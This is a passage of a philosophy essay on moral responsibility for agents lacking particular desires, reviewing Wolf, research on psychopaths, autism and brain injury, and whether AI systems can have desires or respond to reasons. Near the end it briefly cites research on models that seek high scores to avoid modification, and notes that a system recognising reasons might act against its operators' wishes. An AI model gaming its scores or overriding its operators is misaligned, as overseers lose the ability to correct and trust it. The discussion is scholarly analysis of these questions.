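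Wolf concludes that a responsible person's deepest self must also be sane, meaning that the person can tell right from wrong. She considers some Nazis and slaveholders not fully responsible because they could not help having the mistaken values their societies gave them. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* similarly treats JoJo's case as one where the usual theories of the deep self wrongly imply that he is responsible.

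As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Wolf's later theory requires responsible agents to be able to act in accordance with what is true and good. The theory therefore treats praise and blame differently. If a woman is so good that she couldn't have failed to report the rail, she still deserves praise for reporting it, since being able to act badly wouldn't have made her freer. But it is unreasonable to blame someone for failing to do what morality requires if she is psychologically unable to do it.

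This view requires the ability to act on moral reasons, but no particular desire. Fischer and Ravizza hold responsible an agent who recognises moral reasons but would act differently only for money. Wolf would not blame such an agent if only money could have moved her. Wolf's view also conflicts with Arpaly and Schroeder's, on which an agent without any moral desire can deserve blame.

Faraci and Shoemaker tested whether people share Wolf's judgement about JoJo. They gave three groups of 30 students different versions of the story and asked them to rate how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). When the story didn't mention his upbringing, the average was 5.8. When it described his childhood and said the country was cut off from the outside world, the average was 4.77, and no one in that group considered him entirely blameless. In the third version, he also spent a year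 abroad at 21 and learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect. The average for that version was 4.93, not significantly different from the second group's.

Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that Wolf's case doesn't show that a sanity requirement is needed, since JoJo may be ignorant of right and wrong without being unable to learn. They acknowledge the possible reply that if ignorance had lowered the ratings, the year abroad should have raised them again, so perhaps the students thought JoJo *couldn't* learn. They answer that a year abroad may not be enough to remove such deep ignorance, or that JoJo may already have had plenty of chances to learn.

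The survey doesn't settle the matter, because none of the versions states that JoJo is unable to see that torture is wrong. When Faraci and Shoemaker discussed the case in class, their students found such an inability very hard to believe. If the survey respondents didn't believe it either, their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge someone who really had it.

### The four agents again

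The table shows what each theory implies about the agents who noticed the loose handrail and told nobody. "Yes" means the agent is responsible for keeping quiet.

| Theory | Indifferent person | Person with no wish to survive | Agent with no desires | Task-only assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Yes, if she recognises moral reasons | Yes | No, unless a belief can move it | Yes, if it recognises moral reasons and its mechanism is its own |
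| Frankfurt | Yes, unless she is a wanton | Yes, unless he is a wanton | No | Only if it wants its desire to move it |
| Caring theories | Yes | Yes, if his haste reflects what he cares about | No | Yes, if it cares about its work |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Yes, because she is morally indifferent | Yes, but only slightly to blame | Probably not, since it can't act for a reason | Yes, if it is a moral agent |
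| Scanlon and Talbert | Yes | Yes, if he disregarded the danger to others | Probably not, since its silence expresses no judgement | Yes, if its reasoning is rich enough |
| Wolf | Only if she could have acted on the moral reason | Yes | No, unless a belief can move it | Only if it could have acted on the moral reason |

None of the theories requires a wish to survive. A few of them might excuse the man who lacks one, but only for reasons that would apply equally to someone afraid of dying. This is good evidence that the missing desire doesn't matter in itself. The theories also mostly agree about the agent with no desires, mainly because it may be unable to act.

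The theories differ on whether the indifferent person's lack of concern excuses her or makes her blameworthy. On Wolf's theory, it may excuse her by making her unable to act on a moral reason. On Arpaly and Schroeder's, she is to blame for it. Strawson might also exempt her, since he takes lacking a moral sense to mean being impervious to guilt, remorse and feelings of obligation.

Some of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish attributability from accountability. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychopaths are responsible in the first sense but not the second, and Watson holds a similar view. Frankfurt and the caring theorists could therefore be right that the indifferent person's silence expresses who she is, while Wolf is right that it would be unfair to hold her to account for it. But Scanlon and Angela Smith cannot accept this compromise if, as Levy says, they think attributability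 is the only kind of responsibility. Nor can Nelkin, who denies that we can attribute even cruelty to a psychopath.

The description of the indifferent person could also fit someone like the woman on the panel, who agrees that the danger was a reason to report the rail but isn't moved by it. Most of these theories would blame her, and Nelkin counts seeing a moral reason and not caring about it as a vice. Wolf would excuse her only if she couldn't act on the reason.

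The remaining case is the person who can't see the danger to a stranger as a reason at all. Talbert thinks that whether resentment fits her depends on what people believe when they resent someone. The stranger's resentment fits if it involves only the belief that she knowingly left him in danger without any justification, but not if it also involves the belief that she could have seen why this was wrong. Talbert adds that even then, an emotion very much like resentment would fit.

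His opponents could accept much of this. They can agree that the stranger may feel bitter towards her and refuse to have anything more to do with her, since these reactions respond to what she is like. It is harder to justify punishing her, or making her suffer in some other way because she deserves it, if she never had a fair chance to do better. Scanlon's suggestion that we consider each reaction separately helps here, because someone can be a fitting target of one reaction and not another. But it doesn't settle whether resentment is justified by what she is like, as bitterness is, or is harder to justify without that fair chance, as punishment is. The theories still disagree about that.

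## Evidence from people who lack ordinary concern or drive

Whether it is fair to resent the indifferent person may depend on whether she can see the danger to a stranger as a reason. We can decide the answer for her because she is imaginary, but with real people we have to find out. Psychologists have spent decades trying to do so with psychopaths, who seem to care very little about others. Useful comparisons include the many autistic people who have trouble reading other people's feelings but are highly conscientious, and people with brain injuries who can reason about what to do yet hardly ever begin to do it.

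### Who counts as a psychopath

The standard test for psychopathy is the psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 traits from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers usually count anyone who scores at least 30 as a psychopath. Some traits concern personality and emotion, such as superficial charm and a lack of remorse, and others an impulsive, antisocial way of life. According to Sinnott-Armstrong, psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population but a disproportionately large share of prisoners.

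A high score doesn't show that someone is an ordinary person who only lacks concern for others. Only four of the traits are directly about remorse, empathy, depth of feeling and accepting responsibility, so a man could in theory score 0 on all four and still reach 32. The indifferent person could score 2 on all four and still be well below 30 if she is cautious, keeps her job and has never broken the law.

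The checklist also counts juvenile delinquency and the variety of a person's crimes. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) warn that this may exaggerate the link between psychopathy and moral deficits. Questionnaires about personality instead of crime avoid this problem and let researchers test students and the general public. But few of those people are psychopaths, so the results may not apply to people with the highest scores.

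### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

In a 1995 experiment that philosophers still cite, the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a test first used with children. Most children think it would be fine for pupils to speak without raising a hand if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another pupil would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Children as young as three draw this distinction between conventional and moral rules.

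Blair expected psychopaths to treat all rules as conventional. Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that they did the opposite, and tended to say that breaking a conventional rule would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it. Six of the ten men in the group, all held in a secure treatment facility, failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that the staff would release them. That is plausible, but if so, their answers don't reveal what they thought about the rules. Levy mentions another interpretation, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

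In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to choose which half, which was meant to stop them from condemning everything to look virtuous. Those with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others.

Levy objects first that knowing half of the acts belong in each category makes the task easier. A man who is confident that four of eight acts are merely against the rules can classify the rest by elimination. Levy's second objection is that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they thought was wrong, while the prisoners in the later study had to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can make such predictions about a community whose morality she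 rejects. Levy adds that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' scores, and that those with the most severe emotional deficits did somewhat worse.

Levy shows that the retest doesn't establish that psychopaths recognise moral reasons for themselves. But the retest's conclusion is only that there isn't enough evidence to say that they *can't* know what is morally wrong, and Levy's objections don't refute that conclusion.

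Sackris writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed, but Levy counts one of those attempts, by Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam, as partial support for it. Their participants with high psychopathy scores could tell moral from conventional wrongs, but couldn't reliably do so using the fact that no authority could permit the moral ones. So they seem to have learned in some other way which acts are moral wrongs.

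It is also doubtful whether the test measures moral understanding at all. Levy points out that a boxer can give up his right not to be punched, although punching people is a moral matter. Pinching somebody hurts them, but is probably less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A person could therefore do badly on the test because he noticed something true about morality.

### Judging dilemmas

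Other researchers have used moral dilemmas, such as one in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man, although one person dies either way.

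In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. A stress test raised the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths had flatter emotional responses. Yet all three groups followed the usual pattern of being more willing to cause harm at a distance than by physical contact, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

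With only 14 psychopaths, the study isn't strong evidence that there is no difference. In four of the dilemmas, the psychopaths were 20 to 40% more willing to cause harm for other people's benefit, and a larger study might have shown that this wasn't due to chance. The question was also "Would you do it?", which asks about choice rather than right and wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do but not in what they judged acceptable. If that is right, Cima and colleagues asked the question that was more likely to reveal a difference, so the fact that they didn't find one counts for a little more.

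*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples, with 4,376 participants in total, to get around the problem of small samples. Some studies used dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Others asked people to rank reasons for an act, to see whether they put self-interest ahead of principles such as protecting human rights. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers (0.14 squared).

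Even this may be an overestimate, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The researchers also counted it as unusual to sacrifice one person to save five, although a utilitarian would consider this the right answer. However, fewer than one in ten participants came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals. The type of sample made no significant difference to the results, but there were too few prisoners to rule out a larger deficit among the most psychopathic people. In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on people with a clinical diagnosis. According to Sackris, they concluded that psychopaths seem as capable of moral judgement as anyone else.

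An average could also hide a deficit that affects only one kind of reason, as Nadia's total of 76 out of 100 hid her blindness to pain. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers some evidence of such a deficit. People with high and low psychopathy scores gave similar answers about whether it was acceptable to injure someone to achieve a goal. But when someone only frightened the victim, for instance with a threat, the high scorers thought it no worse than an act that affected nobody. If this holds up, and if an agent must be receptive to the actual reason to be responsible, a psychopath might be fully responsible for punching a man and less responsible for terrifying him.

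People with high psychopathy scores might misjudge what others find acceptable, or they might have different standards of their own. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes a study in which some people judged whether they personally found an act acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that people with high scores differ from others in both their own standards and their judgments of what society accepts. Having different standards is a poor excuse in itself, because ordinary bigots have them too.

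### Automatic reactions to wrongdoing

Sinnott-Armstrong helped run the retest in which psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners, but he doesn't think it shows they appreciate what is wrong with murder. Since psychopaths are often skilled liars, he looks for evidence in reactions too fast to fake.

*Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) describes a way of measuring such reactions. Two words flash up in quick succession, such as "murder" and then "baking". The participant must ignore the first and say, within a fraction of a second, whether the second names something morally wrong. People sometimes call baking wrong because they have just seen "murder".

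The researchers use a simple model to separate this effect from ordinary mistakes. With probability *I*, the person judges the second word correctly. If that fails, then with probability *U* the first word determines the answer. If neither happens, the person guesses, and the guess is "wrong" with probability *B*. The chance of calling baking wrong is therefore:

- after "murder": (1 − *I*) × *U* + (1 − *I*) × (1 − *U*) × *B*
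- after a harmless word: (1 − *I*) × (1 − *U*) × *B*

The difference between the two is (1 − *I*) × *U*, so if *U* is zero, the first word has no effect. As an invented example, suppose Greta and Hugo both have an *I* of 0.7 and a *B* of 0.5, but *U* is 0.4 for Greta and 0 for Hugo.

| | Calls baking wrong after "murder" | Calls baking wrong after a harmless word |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | 21% of the time | 9% of the time |
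| Hugo | 15% of the time | 15% of the time |

Hugo and Greta make the same number of mistakes overall, but only Greta reacts to the word "murder" before she can stop herself. In an experiment with 65 students, a shorter time limit reduced *I* but not *U*, as expected if *U* measures something automatic. Across four experiments, participants with stronger psychopathic tendencies had a lower *U* for words about wrongdoing, but not for words that were merely unpleasant.

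Sinnott-Armstrong reports a similar pattern among prisoners. Those with low psychopathy scores reacted automatically to words for moral wrongs, while those with high scores reacted much less or not at all. The high scorers responded normally to other negative words. His account omits the number of prisoners and the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is. He infers that psychopaths can't appreciate moral wrongs, so he thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure facilities that aim at treatment, not retribution.

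It is doubtful that the reactions show a lack of appreciation. Cameron and colleagues think that an automatic moral reaction requires both a feeling and knowledge of a moral rule. Hugo could therefore lack the reaction because he doesn't know that murder is wrong, or because he knows it and feels nothing. The prisoners' normal responses to other unpleasant words show that their feelings weren't dull in general, but they could still have known that murder is wrong and not cared about the victims. The woman on the panel who investigated the fall would probably get the same results as Hugo.

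Brain scans have the same limitation. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 male prisoners while they watched people harm or help each other. When the men were not making explicit moral judgements, those with high psychopathy scores showed less activity in two brain regions while watching harm than while watching help. This may show that they process harm differently, but it doesn't show that they can't recognise harm as a reason. Sackris adds that studies of psychopaths' brains often contradict one another. One review of 25 scanning studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region important for emotion, while an earlier review covering 16 of the same papers had found reduced activity there.

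*Psychopathic female criminals exhibit unexpected patterns of emotional processing* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of imprisoned women who looked at unpleasant images. The results suggest that women with psychopathic traits may be defending themselves against their emotions rather than fearless. If so, some people who seem to feel nothing may be suppressing what they feel.

### Unmoved or unaware?

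David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths are not morally responsible for ignoring certain moral reasons, because an emotional deficit makes them insensitive to those reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replies that this argument depends on an ambiguity in "insensitive", which could mean either unmoved or unaware.

Suppose a psychopath understands other people's distress but doesn't share it. This would explain why their distress doesn't move him, but not why he would be unaware that it is a reason. If he is merely unmoved, it isn't clear why we should exempt him. Finlay thinks it would be too easy to escape blame if one only had to be unmoved by reasons one knew about. Exemption is more plausible if the psychopath is unaware of the reasons, but then he must have trouble *understanding* other people's feelings, not just sharing them.

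Shoemaker could answer, as a judgment internalist would, that someone who is never moved by a reason hasn't recognised it. Finlay doubts that this fits the evidence. Psychopaths give other people's welfare almost no weight when they decide what to do. If their moral judgements expressed the weight they gave to reasons, those judgements should differ greatly from everyone else's, but they differ only slightly. Finlay concludes that psychopaths are trying to report what other people count as right and wrong. He thinks they sometimes make mistakes because they don't fully understand what other people feel.

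Shoemaker told Finlay that he accepts a version of this, on which psychopaths can identify other people's emotions only in the way that someone blind from birth can know the sky is blue. Finlay calls this limitation a deficit in understanding, since knowing exactly what an emotion is like is different from sharing it.

For the sake of argument, Finlay accepted Shoemaker's assumption that psychopaths are noticeably bad at moral judgement. That assumption relied on Blair's experiment, and the later reviews make it much less certain. If psychopaths make few mistakes about morality, there is little reason to think that they are unaware of moral reasons, and the case for exempting them is weaker. They would be people who know what they are doing to others and aren't moved by it. The findings about fear are the main exception, because someone who doesn't understand why a threat is bad for the victim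 may be unaware of a reason.

### What a psychopath can intend

Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame even if they know the moral rules, because how much blame an act deserves depends on what the agent intended and which considerations the agent knew about. He returns to the anthropologist who knows a community's rules without accepting them. If a psychopath in a slaveholding society fails to help hunt down an escaped slave, his neighbours consider this a serious wrong, but he deserves no blame because the rule he broke isn't a genuine moral requirement. When he breaks a genuine requirement, such as the rule against assault, he sees it the same way, as just another rule that other people take seriously.

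This comparison leaves out that when the psychopath commits an assault, he knows he is hurting somebody as well as breaking a rule. Levy replies that the psychopath doesn't see the pain as a distinctively moral reason. But victims are likely to resent that he hurt them knowingly, whatever kind of reason he took their pain to be. Talbert's defence of blame starts from this point.

Levy's other argument concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. Some psychopaths seem to be bad at this. One prisoner told interviewers that he planned to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these. Levy thinks that a person is a being with plans and projects, and that someone who can't imagine having a future can't properly grasp what a person is. On his view, such a psychopath can intend to hurt his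 victim, as one might intend to hurt an animal, but he can't intend the special harm of wrecking a person's life. Levy cites a murderer who said that his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life".

This would explain why some psychopaths seem baffled by the fuss about their crimes. But a person with severe amnesia may be unable to relive any of his past and still know that killing a man ends the man's plans, so knowing this may not require much skill at imagining one's own future. Levy also accepts that the argument may not apply to successful psychopaths, who carry out long-term plans. It therefore doesn't excuse the indifferent person, who is good at looking after her own interests. If anyone is excused on this argument, the reason is a failure of imagination, not a missing desire.

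### Psychopaths are often bad at selfishness too

Many psychopaths often act rashly and against their own interests, whereas we might expect them to be efficient egoists if they lacked only concern for others. Finlay suggests this is because concern for other people and concern for one's own future may both depend on vividly imagining how somebody who isn't here now would feel. Someone who does this badly will be careless about his victims and, to a lesser extent, about the prison sentence he faces.

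In *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, violent offenders and other people exchanged money with a partner over several rounds, aiming to earn as much as possible. Offenders with higher scores for an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle treated their partners less fairly, but they did not clearly do so to make more money. Psychopathic offenders can recognise norms and punish people who break them, so they seem unlikely to have misunderstood what was fair.

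Paul Litton argues that psychopaths have general deficits of rationality. On his view, someone who could govern himself rationally in every other respect would also be able to understand moral considerations and act on them. If psychopaths can't do this, we should find that they also reason badly about other things, and to some extent we do. If he is right, an indifferent person who can judge and act on all her other reasons probably has the ability to respond to moral ones, even if she never uses it. But showing that the deficits occur together isn't enough to establish Litton's view, because impulsiveness and indifference could have a common cause, or could appear together because the psychopathy checklist selects people who have both.

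Finlay suggests instead that psychopaths may be morally but not criminally responsible, because it is unjust to punish people for what they couldn't avoid but not unjust to judge that their characters are bad. This sounds like the reverse of Shoemaker's view, on which psychopaths may be criminally but not morally responsible. But much of the difference is verbal, because what Finlay here calls moral responsibility is close to attributability, and Shoemaker agrees that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them.

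Marion Godman and Anneli Jefferson doubt that psychopaths' deficits are enough to exempt them from moral responsibility. Some writers want to excuse psychopaths from moral blame but keep some legal consequences for their crimes, to prevent harm and affirm the rules they broke. Godman and Jefferson argue that similar reasons could support holding psychopaths morally accountable too. They may be right that blaming psychopaths does some good, but that doesn't show that the blame is fitting, just as deterring crime by punishing an innocent man wouldn't show that he was guilty.

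Psychopaths usually pass the rest of Fischer and Ravizza's test without much trouble. A psychopath who decides not to shoplift because a guard is watching has reacted to a reason, which is enough for weak reactivity. He may also own the mechanism that produces his actions, since he has learned over his lifetime that his choices affect people and that they hold him to account. But if he has never accepted that anyone could fairly resent him, he fails the fair-target condition, unless Fischer drops that condition.

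### Autism and the role of empathy

Jeanette Kennett compared psychopaths with autistic people in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She took both groups to lack ordinary empathy, yet only psychopaths are indifferent to morality. Many autistic people care a great deal about fairness, and work out by explicit reasoning what others pick up from a face or a tone of voice. Kennett concluded that a lack of empathy can't explain psychopaths' indifference to morality. In her view, which is closer to Kant's than to Hume's, moral agency depends on a concern to find out what one has reason to do and to act accordingly.

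The main objection is that this misdescribes autistic people. They often have difficulty with cognitive empathy, which means they find it hard to tell what someone else is feeling, especially if that person isn't autistic. But once they realise that someone is suffering, many are as upset as anyone else, and some are overwhelmed. Psychopaths have almost the opposite problem, since they may read other people well enough to manipulate them without sharing any of their distress.

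Suppose an autistic man doesn't notice that an old man on the stairs looks nervous, but does notice that the handrail is loose, works out that somebody could fall, and reports it. So a person can recognise a moral reason without the usual sensitivity to faces. But if he reports the rail partly because he would hate anyone to get hurt, he has the concern that the indifferent person lacks, and we can't draw conclusions about her from his case.

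Kennett's comparison is still a problem for anyone who says that moral agency requires typical empathy, but less so for a Humean. Even if an autistic person acts purely from duty, the wish to do what is right is a desire, like Dermot's in the story of the promise. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent could act on a moral reason without any moral desire.

### People who can decide but seldom begin

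Damage to the frontal lobes or the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help start actions) can cause severe apathy. In extreme cases, a person may sit in a chair all day unless somebody speaks to him. He isn't paralysed, and he isn't necessarily sad. He answers questions sensibly and may do a task well if asked, but he stops when he has finished.

Walter, a hypothetical patient, sees a loose handrail. If asked, he would say that someone could fall and that he ought to tell the caretaker, but nobody asks and he says nothing. He seems receptive to reasons, so the question is whether he is reactive to them. He would have reported the rail if his wife had told him to. Her request is a reason, so this looks like enough for weak reactivity.

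However, her request could either give Walter an additional reason or merely get him started. Suppose instead that his wife only asks, "What are you going to do now?", which gives him no reason to report the rail. If Walter then goes to the caretaker, her question got him moving, but his own judgement about the danger determined what he did. This would show that his reasoning is reactive to moral reasons when he is prompted. It wouldn't show that the same is true when he is unprompted, because the prompt may bring a different mechanism into operation, as Fischer and Ravizza think a burst of energy does for the addict Brown.

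If Walter's prompted and unprompted reasoning are different mechanisms, he isn't responsible for keeping quiet when he is alone, though he might be responsible for keeping quiet after his wife has asked him what he is going to do. If they are the same mechanism, he passes the test in both situations, but blaming him for keeping quiet when nobody has prompted him seems harsh. We could say that he is responsible but hardly blameworthy, as Fischer and Ravizza say about Fred, who was too frightened to leave his house.

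It is hard to say whether Walter lacks a desire. He is disposed to report the rail, in that he would do it if someone prompted him, but he almost never starts anything on his own. He may care about the stranger as much as he did before his injury. His silence could look exactly like the indifferent person's, but his wife would attribute it to his illness, and nobody who knew him would take it as a sign of contempt.

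### When only a desire is missing

None of these people perfectly matches an agent who lacks one desire and nothing else. Psychopaths tend to be impulsive and dishonest as well as indifferent, brain injuries rarely affect only one ability, and autism needn't involve any lack of concern. These differences limit some inferences more than others.

One person who lacks concern for others but is clearly responsible for what he does would be enough to show that responsibility doesn't require concern, whatever other deficits he has. But a hundred people who lack concern and aren't responsible wouldn't show that the lack of concern excuses them, because they might all be excused by an inability to control their impulses. Evidence from psychopaths can therefore count more heavily against the view that responsibility requires concern than in favour of it, provided that we can agree on a clear case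 of responsibility. That is difficult, since philosophers who think concern is necessary will deny that any psychopath is a clear case.

A better approach is to separate the traits that make up psychopathy and ask which affect moral judgement. The results so far are mixed. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found a correlation of 0.13 between meanness and unusual answers to dilemmas, which wasn't statistically significant, but they had only four results to combine. In the later study by Marshall and colleagues, 191 students ranked reasons for and against various acts. Students who described themselves as selfish, uncaring and manipulative gave less weight to moral principles, with a correlation of −0.29. For coldheartedness, which is closer to a simple lack of feeling for others, the correlation was only −0.08 and could easily have been due to chance.

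Coldheartedness is also the trait that best fits the indifferent person, so this result weakly supports the view that she can recognise moral reasons. It is only weak support because a rather cold student may still care about a few people, while the indifferent person cares about nobody.

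## Applying the test to AI systems

Natural agents rarely lack one desire and nothing else, but engineers may be able to build an agent that does. They choose much of what they train an AI system to pursue. They can also run the same system thousands of times in slightly different situations, so they can carry out the scenarios in Fischer and Ravizza's test, which we mostly have to imagine for people. Before relying on the results, we need to know whether the system has anything that counts as a desire and whether anything it does could count as a response to a reason.

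### Whether an AI system wants anything

An AI system doesn't need feelings to have a desire in the functional sense. The usual picture of an artificial agent comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and then it receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's way of choosing so as to make this total as large as possible on average:

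*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ is the one after it, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes next and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that.

An agent trained with reward does not necessarily want reward. Trainers use the reward to shape the agent, and the finished agent may not represent it at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right through the level instead. If that agent has a desire, it is to get to the right, because that is what it is disposed to do. Similarly, trainers who reward a system only for finishing its work within the rules could end up with a system that wants something slightly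 different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a program that plays Atari video games. The program uses the screen image and the score to learn which joystick movements tend to earn points. It is disposed to bring about high scores, so it may have a desire in the functional sense. But it has no concept of itself as a player and no grasp of anything outside the game. It couldn't represent a request to lose so that a child could win, let alone treat that request as a reason. An agent can therefore have a desire in this sense and still fall far short of passing Fischer and Ravizza's test.

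Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are more promising candidates. They first learn to predict text, and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning and connect them to tools so that they can carry out tasks. Suppose such a system has to repair a faulty program. When it can't open one file, it looks for a copy, and when its first repair fails, it tries another. This is better evidence of a desire than anything a thermostat does, because the system finds new ways to reach the same result.

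It isn't evidence of feeling, though, and people's impressions of such systems are a poor guide. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite a classic experiment in which viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. They accept that AI systems' abilities may support describing them as if they had goals, but treat each stronger description as a separate question.

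It is also hard to tell which of a model's desires are basic. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks a high score for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The two behave alike while somebody is scoring them. A model may also pursue scores in programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. So a company that tries to build a system with a single basic desire needs evidence that it has succeeded.

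### Whether reasons can guide a language model

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't guided by reasons at all. Slightly simplified, the argument is this:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
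3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models aren't morally responsible for anything.

Keshet explains the second step with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks a model's text likewise has meaning only because people interpret it. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then picks one, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet attributes this variation to randomness, not choice. On this view, models that write out a chain of reasoning first are only producing more tokens in the same way.

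Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but the case that a model responds to reasons doesn't have to rely on randomness. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of refusing when asked to forge a prescription, but only a 3% chance when the prescription is a prop for a school play. The random draw adds a little noise, but the difference between the two probabilities comes from how the model processes the facts. We should look for a response to reasons in that processing.

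Keshet argues that models fail even the standard set by theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, because statistical correlations govern what the models do. But describing a mechanism statistically doesn't show that reasons play no part in it. A neuroscientist could describe a judge's deliberation entirely in terms of cells and chemicals, and the judge might still have acquitted the defendant because the witness was lying.

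Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role. If some state in the model registers the danger to a patient and combines with other states to produce a refusal, they think it can be a recognition of the danger, whatever the model is made of. Keshet answers that matching outputs to inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a fair objection to anyone who looks only at outputs, as the example of the agent who follows a moral rulebook shows. But functionalists can also look at how the system produces those outputs.

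Part of Keshet's argument also rests on an incomplete account of training. Keshet writes that models learn from human text and sample their own outputs only after training ends. But in reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts during training and a grader scores them. This makes it harder to argue from the training method that a model can only reproduce patterns in human text, though it doesn't give the model commitments.

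In Keshet's example of what is missing, a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. This suggests testing whether a model shown both answers would withdraw one, explain why, and act accordingly in new cases. If it did, this objection would lose much of its force. Keshet could still insist that nothing meant anything to the model, but that claim would no longer be based on something the model failed to do.

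### Tracking somebody else's reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory to explain when people have meaningful human control over an autonomous system, such as a weapon or a self-driving car. One condition is that the system's behaviour should track the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Another is that we can trace what it does back to somebody who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

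A system can meet these conditions without responding to reasons itself. Suppose a hospital pump stops giving a drug as soon as a nurse records an allergy. The pump's behaviour changes when there is a reason for it to change, but the nurse recognised the reason. If the nurse hasn't recorded a patient's allergy, the pump keeps giving the drug, even if a note in the same computer mentions a rash after the last dose. An AI assistant that read the note and connected the rash with the drug would do some of the recognising itself.

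Meaningful human control helps to show that *people* are responsible for what a system does. It can conflict with the system's own responsiveness to reasons, because a system that recognised reasons for itself might notice one its operators had missed and act against their wishes.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, also sets aside the system's own responsibility. Brophy proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction, for deciding whether a language model behaves well enough for a morally sensitive job such as running a driverless bus. Brophy assumes that models are not moral agents, and thinks that reliable behaviour matters more than moral agency in deciding whether to use them. This approach is reasonable for a transport authority, but a bus could meet all ten criteria without our knowing whether it brakes for the reason that a pedestrian could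 get hurt.

### Changing one fact at a time

A better test of receptivity is to change the reasons in a case and see whether the model's judgement changes. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for such tests in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where one of the researchers, Joshua May, teaches. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent model should therefore judge the lie differently if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday.

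The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers give two models 200 short cases and ask whether the act in each case would be wrong. They repeat each question first unchanged, then with one irrelevant fact changed, and then with one relevant fact changed to reverse the right verdict. They keep each trained model and its standing instructions the same throughout, because these are the nearest thing it has to a mechanism.

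| What changes | Verdicts that should change | Model A's changes | Model B's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 200 | 4 (2%) | 6 (3%) |
| One irrelevant fact | 0 of 200 | 10 (5%) | 80 (40%) |
| One relevant fact | 200 of 200 | 168 (84%) | 92 (46%) |

Model B changes its verdict almost as often when the day of the week changes as when a relevant fact changes. The difference between the two rates is only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the relevant facts may make no difference to its verdicts. For Model A the difference is 79 points, with a margin of about 6. If the researchers had changed only relevant facts, Model B would have seemed to recognise nearly half of the reasons.

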